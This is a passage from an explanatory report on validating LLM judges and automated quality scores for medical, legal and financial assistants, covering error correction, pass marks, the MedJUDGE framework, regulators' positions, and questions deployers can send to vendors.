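Correction also matters when a developer compares two products. Arawjo found that significance tests on raw judge scores too often report differences that don't exist. For many agreement statistics, the risk was highest when the judge's agreement with people was "almost perfect", probably because such a judge has little random error, so even a slight bias towards one product looks statistically significant.

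Small expert samples limit what the correction can do. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) concludes that 48 rated answers per condition are too few for a precise corrected figure. In that paper, the difference between two test conditions was 11.3 percentage points by the judge's raw verdicts, 3.2 after correction, and 7.0 by the main human rater's verdicts. Arawjo's software reports no statistics with fewer than 15 human labels, but that is only a minimum for the calculations. If 2% of answers are unsafe, a random sample of 15 has a 74% chance of containing no unsafe ones.

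### Choosing a pass mark

*How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric* (Sarmah, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method based on how banks manage the risks of their models. The developer identifies what could go wrong and how much risk the people responsible will accept, and turns that into a permitted error rate. People then label a set of answers, and software finds the pass mark that keeps errors within that rate on part of the set and tests it on the rest.

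The researchers, from the investment company BlackRock, tried this on the faithfulness scores of three libraries, Ragas, DeepEval and UpTrain, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They used 7,703 answers that people had labelled as hallucinated or not. One of their methods searches for the highest pass mark that still accepts a required share of the answers labelled as not hallucinated.

| Sound answers that must pass | Ragas | DeepEval | UpTrain |
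|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 0.31 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 97.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A pass mark of 0 accepts every answer, including all the hallucinated ones. The target limits how many sound answers the judge rejects, so a stricter target lowers the pass mark. For high-stakes advice, the developer should instead limit the share of unsafe answers that pass, then check how many sound ones the judge rejects. Another of the paper's methods allows this, for example by setting the pass mark so that only 5% of hallucinated answers pass.

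Another method, conformal prediction, can leave an answer undecided when its score doesn't separate the two labels reliably enough. At 90% confidence, it left 62% to 64% of answers undecided, depending on the library. Experts could review these, but they would have to read most of the set. A stronger judge than GPT-4o-mini might leave fewer answers undecided.

The researchers also removed about a fifth of the answers they had meant to score, because Ragas or UpTrain returned no score for them. In live use, unscored answers still reach users, so the developer needs a rule for them, and the safest is to send them to a person for review.

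The right pass mark also depends on how many answers experts can review. Suppose a stricter mark raised the hospital judge's sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.95 but lowered its specificity from 0.90 to 0.70. The judge would flag 3,130 answers instead of 1,160, and 10 unsafe answers would pass instead of 20. Catching each additional unsafe answer would require 197 more reviews on average. That might be worthwhile for fatal drug interactions but not for minor side effects, and clinicians are better placed than engineers to decide.

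The developer needs to test the chosen cutoff's error rates on expert-rated answers that weren't used to choose it. *AI Consilium* used 110 physician-rated cases to calibrate its judge and kept another 190 for evaluating the AI systems. That prevents the systems' results from influencing the calibration, but testing the judge would require physicians to rate some of the 190 as well.

### The MedJUDGE framework

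MedJUDGE sets stricter requirements for a judge as the risk to patients increases. The table lists some of the main requirements, which Li and colleagues group under validity, safety and accountability.

| | Tier A: low risk | Tier B: moderate risk | Tier C: high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Research and education | Work that a person checks before clinical use | Decisions about patients' care |
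| Expert panel | One site | Specialists from several sites | Several institutions, with replication |
| Monitoring | Record versions and dates | Recalibrate every quarter | Continuous |
| Highest error rate for the judging system | 30% | 10% | 5% |

A judge that checks medication advice without human review would probably belong in Tier C.

In every tier, the judge first has to pass three tests. Its scores should vary by less than 5% when the developer changes either the order of the answers or the rating scale. The correlation between score and length should be below 0.2 on answers of similar quality. Li and colleagues would not deploy a judge that fails any of these tests.

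A hospital adds experts until each new one changes the agreement statistic by less than 0.05, rather than using a prescribed number. This is sensible for measuring agreement, but the statistic can stabilize on a sample with very few unsafe answers, so the hospital still has to work out how many answers it needs.

A more serious weakness of the limits on error rates is that a judge can meet them without catching any unsafe answers. If 2% of answers are unsafe, a judge that passes everything is wrong only 2% of the time and meets even the Tier C limit, while the hospital's judge, with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90, is wrong 10% of the time and fails it. A separate limit on the miss rate would fix this. Li and colleagues say their thresholds are starting points that need testing on real clinical tasks.

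The framework is more useful for judges that work in sequence, because their errors accumulate. If three judges check accuracy, medication safety and clarity, and each is independently wrong 15% of the time, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.85³ = 39%.

### Repeating the validation after a change

None of the 49 studies that Li and colleagues reviewed tested whether a judge's performance stayed the same over time. Once a judge is in use, they recommend regularly rerunning a fixed set of cases with known correct verdicts and investigating if the results move by more than 5%. They also recommend a formal review if people override more than 15% of the judge's verdicts.

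A fixed set can reveal that a supplier has changed the judge model, but not that the assistant has begun to make different errors. A judge can be much better at assessing one system's answers than another's. Fiedler measured this with Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for those from Gemma 3. Using one model's calibration to correct both models' scores can be worse than not correcting them. In the biology test, this shared correction produced a confident result in favour of the less accurate model.

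An update to an assistant can have the same effect as switching to another model. After a major update, experts therefore need to rate a new sample of the assistant's answers, even if the judge and its prompt have not changed.

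## What regulators and deployers should require

As of December 2026, no major US, EU or UK rule on medical, financial or legal advice sets a passing score for faithfulness, answer relevancy or summarization. Developers can include these scores in their evidence, but no regulator has agreed to accept them on their own. Many assistants reach users without any regulator examining them first, so the hospital, bank or law firm that deploys one has to decide what evidence to demand.

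### Medical assistants in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software only if it counts as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, explains which tools do not. Such a tool has to meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace.
2. It works from medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
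3. It supports a clinician's decisions without replacing or directing the clinician's judgement.
4. It lets the clinician review the basis for each recommendation independently, instead of relying mainly on the software.

An assistant like the NICE one could meet all four criteria if it showed the doctor the guideline passage behind each answer. The FDA also lists patient summaries, such as discharge papers, as meeting the third criterion. A hospital could therefore buy a tool for summarising records that the FDA has never examined.

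Urgency can determine whether software counts as a device. Software that predicts a patient's risk of a heart attack over the next 24 hours is subject to review because a clinician is unlikely to have time to check the prediction, while similar software that predicts long-term risk may escape review.

Software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers is a device, but the FDA chooses not to enforce device requirements for some low-risk functions and for some clinician tools that offer a single recommendation. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) describes a similar relaxation for general wellness products.

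For tools that the four criteria exempt from review, the FDA recommends that developers describe the clinical studies that validated the tool's output, so that clinicians can judge how well it would work for their own patients. A faithfulness score does not give clinicians that information. The FDA's recommendation is not binding, and the agency has withdrawn its separate guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, as Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) reports.

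The FDA has not yet decided what evidence it wants for devices that use generative AI. In August 2026 it asked for ideas in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it describes as neither draft nor final guidance. The paper received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Formal policy could take months or years, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later.

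The paper still gives the best indication of how the FDA might treat LLM judges. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA applications, quotes its main proposals. Device makers would first run large automated tests on the finished product, since a good score for the underlying model would not be enough. They would set the methods and acceptance criteria beforehand. Whoever judged the answers would have to be independent of both the device maker and the developer of the underlying model, and this requirement "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM". A company that used one model as both assistant and judge would probably not meet it.

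Innolitics adds that developers must validate an LLM judge against a sample rated by people. This is sensible, but it appears to be the consultancy's own interpretation rather than a quotation from the FDA.

The paper also proposes clinical confirmation, because automated tests may not show how a device performs in real use. It lists five approaches, in order of increasing rigour:

1. Test the device on past patients' data.
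2. Run it alongside normal care with its output hidden (shadow deployment).
3. Have actors play patients.
4. Have clinicians judge its handling of real cases.
5. Run a prospective study, which could be a randomised trial.

The FDA suggests that not every device would need a prospective study. Covington points out that the paper does not specify how much evidence each level of risk would require.

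### Medical assistants in the EU and the UK

The EU's Medical Device Regulation generally puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher. An independent body then has to assess it before sale, and the manufacturer has to prepare a clinical evaluation. AI devices that need this assessment are also high-risk under the EU's AI Act, which requires developers to state the system's accuracy and the metrics they used in its instructions. The Act does not prescribe the metrics, so a hospital could find a faithfulness score in the instructions and still have to work out what it meant.

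The Act originally applied these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028 at the latest. A hospital therefore needs to ask which date a vendor is working to and check it against the law in force.

In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates software with a medical purpose. Manufacturers can certify most devices in the lowest risk class themselves. Since June 2025, manufacturers selling in Great Britain have had stricter duties to monitor their devices and report serious incidents.

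### Banks and investment advice

On 17 April 2026, US bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, their guidance on model risk, with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance excludes generative AI because the technology is new and changing quickly, so a bank can't cite it as approval of its assistant's test scores. The guidance is also unenforceable, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices. Regulators plan to request information about generative AI, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

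Banks can still apply the guidance's principles. It recommends validating vendor products even when the code is secret, and having experts who are independent enough to object. It also recommends comparing a model's output with real-world outcomes. A faithfulness metric compares the output only with a document, so it would not satisfy the last principle.

Rules on investment advice focus on the client. In the US, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation Best Interest requires brokers to have a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation is in a retail customer's best interest. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority requires firms that give personal recommendations to consider the client's objectives and ability to bear losses. Firms still have these duties when software writes the advice. The reply recommending a share fund to a client who needed her money in two years had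 near-perfect scores, but it would be hard to defend under either rule.

### Lawyers' duty to check

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, advises US lawyers on the ethics of using generative AI. Under the opinion, how much a lawyer needs to verify depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who wants AI summaries of many contracts does not need to read every contract if they have already read a smaller set themselves and found the tool's summaries of those contracts accurate.

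This is the closest any of these rules comes to accepting a test in place of a full review. But the lawyer in the example runs the test personally and compares the summaries with the contracts. A vendor's summarization score would not give the same assurance. The opinion is also advisory, since each state sets its own binding rules.

Courts have held lawyers responsible for what they file. In June 2025, after two cases involving false citations, England's High Court warned that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources. A high faithfulness score would not excuse a lawyer who cited an overruled case.

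### NIST and TRIPOD-LLM

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance on testing AI. In January 2026, NIST announced a draft, NIST AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft covers how to define a test's purpose, run the test and report the results. NIST considers automated tests useful when evaluators are short of time, expertise or money, but acknowledges that they can't meet every evaluation goal. It has also published statistical methods for expressing the uncertainty in test scores, which a buyer could cite when a vendor reports an average without a margin of error.

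Vendors may cite a different NIST project to support faithfulness scores. In webinar slides, NIST (2026) describes "measurement probes" that split an AI system's output into claims and have an LLM judge check each claim against its cited source. This method closely resembles faithfulness scoring, so it is likely to miss the same problems.

An earlier NIST pilot (NIST, 2025) comes closer to testing fitness for use. It combined tests of the model, deliberate attempts to make it fail, and trials with users, and it collected both experts' judgements and users' impressions.

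TRIPOD-LLM, published in 2025, is a checklist for researchers reporting studies of LLMs in healthcare. Its 19 main items and 50 sub-items cover details such as the model version, the prompts and how people labelled the data. It sets no standard of performance, so a study could satisfy every item while showing that a product is dangerous. A hospital can still use it to check a vendor's study for missing details.

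### Whether scores should count towards approval

The argument for accepting scores alone is that regulators and deployers should require less demanding evidence when errors do less harm. *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, argues that requirements should be proportional to risk. It contrasts a tool that gives a patient information to discuss at a later appointment with one that recommends changing her medication immediately. The Chamber does not propose approving either tool on scores alone, but a developer could extend its argument to support doing so for the safest tools.

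That seems reasonable for a tool like Orange's assistant for staff questions, where most errors would waste a few minutes. It is harder to be sure that a medical tool will stay low-risk, because a patient who asks for a clinic's opening hours may go on to mention chest pain. According to Innolitics, the FDA would assess realistic conversations for this reason, and would not treat advice as less directive just because it ends with "talk to your doctor".

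A second view is that LLM judges should decide which answers experts read. Innolitics suggests that people label 1,000 answers instead of 10,000, and that developers use those labels to train a judge to rate the rest. At the prices in the Rwandan study, having one clinician rate all 10,000 would cost about $91,700. Having the clinician rate 1,000 and the most expensive LLM judge rate the other 9,000 would cost about $10,250. The judge could also retest the product every night.

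The savings depend on how many unsafe answers the judge misses. If 2% of answers are unsafe, the 1,000 rated answers contain only about 20 unsafe ones, so a measured sensitivity of 0.90 has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. Innolitics proposed in 2024 that engineers and radiologists audit an LLM grader, with a target acceptance rate above 95%. If this means accepting 95% of its verdicts, a judge that passed every answer would reach 98% at the same 2% rate without catching any unsafe answers.

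Judges also vary greatly in how much reading they can spare clinicians. The Mayo Clinic's judge could have spared physicians most of it, but DeLucia and colleagues' judges would have spared clinicians almost none.

A third view is that the scores should have no role in approval. The developer usually chooses the judge, the prompt and the questions, and the scores can miss the errors that experts care about most, as they did in Enguehard and colleagues' study of contracts. People who approve a product on its scores may also feel less need to read the answers.

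Excluding scores completely would discard some useful warnings. Experts can't reread thousands of answers after every update, and they make mistakes too. According to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026), the FDA also says generative AI devices may accept too wide a range of inputs for traditional testing to be practical.

A low score on a reference-free metric is a good reason to delay a release and investigate, but a high score should not be enough to approve a product that gives high-stakes advice. Experts can use an automated judge to reduce the number of outputs they read once they have measured how often it misses the errors that matter for that product.

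The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the developer monitors it closely afterwards. Innolitics favours this, arguing that monitoring catches failures that no earlier study could predict and that the cost of studies can bankrupt a company before it has any revenue. But if the monitoring relies on a judge that misses omissions, patients could be harmed without anyone noticing. A regulator that accepts this trade-off should require a measured miss rate for the monitoring as well.

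### Demands that rise with the risk

The FDA's paper grades risk by how directly a tool leads to action and how much harm a wrong answer could do. A deployer can use the same two questions and add a third: whether the person who receives the answer could spot an error. That gives three practical levels:

- Low risk: errors are cheap and easy to reverse, as with an assistant that finds pages in a staff handbook.
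- Moderate risk: a professional checks every answer against its source before acting, as Lewis and colleagues expect doctors to do with the NICE assistant.
- High risk: a member of the public acts on the advice, or a professional has no realistic chance to check it, such as a doctor who reads a discharge summary instead of the full record.

The table lists seven demands and the lowest risk level at which each should apply. The costs are rough estimates based on an assumed ten minutes per expert rating, the time physicians needed to grade a summary in Croxford and colleagues' study.

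| Demand | Failure it addresses | Who can supply it | Rough cost | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose and list of harmful errors | The test measures something that doesn't affect safety | Developer, with the deployer's experts | A few days of expert time | Low |
| Judge's model, version, prompt and settings | Nobody can interpret or repeat the score | Developer | Almost nothing | Low |
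| Miss rate for each criterion, on local expert labels | The judge passes dangerous answers | Deployer's experts label, developer runs the judge | About 23 hours to prepare 138 seeded errors, plus a check on natural ones | Moderate |
| Sample rated by independent experts who can't see the scores | Errors that no metric looks for, and scores inflated by optimisation | Outside experts or the deployer's own | 100 hours for 300 answers with two raters | Moderate |
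| Study with users | People misunderstand good answers or leave out symptoms | Developer, with outside researchers | About $5,000 to pay 340 people $15 each, plus the researchers' time | High, if the public acts on the advice |
| Monitoring and incident reporting | New kinds of question and rare harms | Both | About $1,200 a month for a judge to read 10,000 answers, plus expert review | Low, starting with a log of complaints |
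| Revalidation after changes | An update makes the old results invalid | Developer gives notice, both retest | Part of the original cost each time | Low, starting with a rerun of fixed questions |

The list of harmful errors should include unnecessary alarm as well as false reassurance. An assistant that sends every patient to the emergency department will rarely miss a heart attack, but it will waste patients' time and fill the hospital. The FDA's paper and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce recommend considering both kinds of error.

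Some developers will object that their judge's prompt is a trade secret. They can share it in confidence, much as the FDA proposes to let model developers file technical details privately. If a developer refuses, the deployer can ask to run the judge on its own labelled answers, which would show how often the judge misses errors but not why.

Developers and healthcare providers also disagree about who should do the evaluation. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups have urged the FDA to make developers responsible for these devices, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate them. Their argument is reasonable for the judge, the prompt and the record of updates, which the developer controls. But only the hospital knows what its patients ask, and a judge may behave differently in another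 language or specialty. A fair contract could have the developer pay for local validation while the hospital chooses the cases and the raters.

Small clinics and law firms may not be able to afford 100 hours of expert time. Several could share one rated sample, with each adding a few dozen answers from its own work. If the local answers were rated much worse than the shared ones, that clinic or firm would need a larger sample before relying on the product.

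The user study needs 340 people for an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 45% to 60% in the share who choose the right level of care. A company whose assistant advises the public can probably afford this. Simulated patients would be cheaper, but in Bean and colleagues' trial they did not predict how real people performed.

Incident reports should record the question, the answer, the retrieved passages and the software version so that investigators can work out what went wrong. The contract should state who can switch the assistant off. Covington notes that the FDA has asked whether contracts and technical controls could help device makers detect changes to another company's model. A deployer can likewise require notice of any change to the assistant, the judge or the underlying models.

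### A vendor file with three high scores

Suppose a company offers the same assistant to a hospital, a law firm and a bank. Its file reports average scores on 500 answers and 500 summaries: faithfulness 0.96, answer relevancy 0.93 and summarization 0.88. The file doesn't name the judge or include any expert ratings.

If each of 500 answers contains ten claims, a faithfulness of 0.96 means that 200 of the 5,000 claims failed. Under the Ragas rule, a claim fails if the source does not support it. Under DeepEval's default rule, a claim fails only if the source contradicts it, so the claims that passed could include many that the source never mentioned. The 200 failures could be spread over 200 answers or make up every claim in 20 answers.

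The relevancy score depends on how the company handled refusals. If it used Ragas and 20 refusals scored 0, the other 480 answers averaged 0.97. If it excluded refusals from the average, the 0.93 covers only the questions the assistant tried to answer.

The summarization score could hide the most serious problem. With DeepEval's five questions and no false claims, the company would average 0.88 if 40% of summaries scored 1.0 and 60% scored 0.8. Each summary in that 60% would lack the answer to one of the five questions, and for a hospital the missing answer might be that the patient takes warfarin.

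The file does not fully meet any of the seven demands. It might justify a trial for a low-risk use once the company has stated the purpose and identified the judge. It is not enough for any of these customers to start relying on the assistant's advice.

### Questions to send back

All three customers should ask:

1. Which software, version and settings produced each score? If it was DeepEval, did you penalise claims that the source doesn't mention?
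2. Which model was the judge, what was its prompt, and does the assistant use the same model?
3. Who wrote the test questions, which ones did you leave out, and how did you score refusals?
4. Did you choose the judge and the pass mark before or after seeing the results?
5. Of the answers that experts considered unsafe, what share did the judge pass? Please give the number of unsafe answers and a separate figure for each kind of error.
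6. Can we see the 50 lowest-scoring answers and a random 50 that passed?
7. What has changed since the test, and how will you tell us about the next change?

The hospital should add:

1. Is this product for clinicians or patients, and is it a medical device? If you believe it's exempt from review, which rule exempts it?
2. If we delete the anticoagulant from 50 discharge summaries, how many will your judge flag?
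3. When patients used the assistant, how many sought care too late, and how many went to hospital unnecessarily?
4. How soon after a guideline changes does the assistant stop using the old version?

The law firm should add:

1. Which jurisdictions did you test, and how does the assistant detect that a court has overruled a case?
2. How often did lawyers who couldn't see the scores find that a cited authority didn't govern the question?
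3. How often did an answer omit an exception or a deadline that those lawyers considered essential?
4. Can we test the assistant on contracts that we have already reviewed, without your company keeping our clients' information?

The bank should add:

1. Does the assistant see the client's income, savings and deadlines, or only the product documents?
2. If two clients ask the same question but one needs the money in two years, does the recommendation change?
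3. Which qualified advisers rated the recommendations for suitability, and how many did they reject?
4. When we change an interest rate, how long could the assistant continue to quote the old one?

A company that has never measured its automated judge's miss rate may still have a good product. A hospital could check by running the product in a shadow deployment and having its clinicians rate a random sample of 300 hidden answers. Even if they found none unsafe, the true rate of unsafe answers could be about 1%, so the hospital would have to decide whether that was acceptable for the intended use or rate more answers first.
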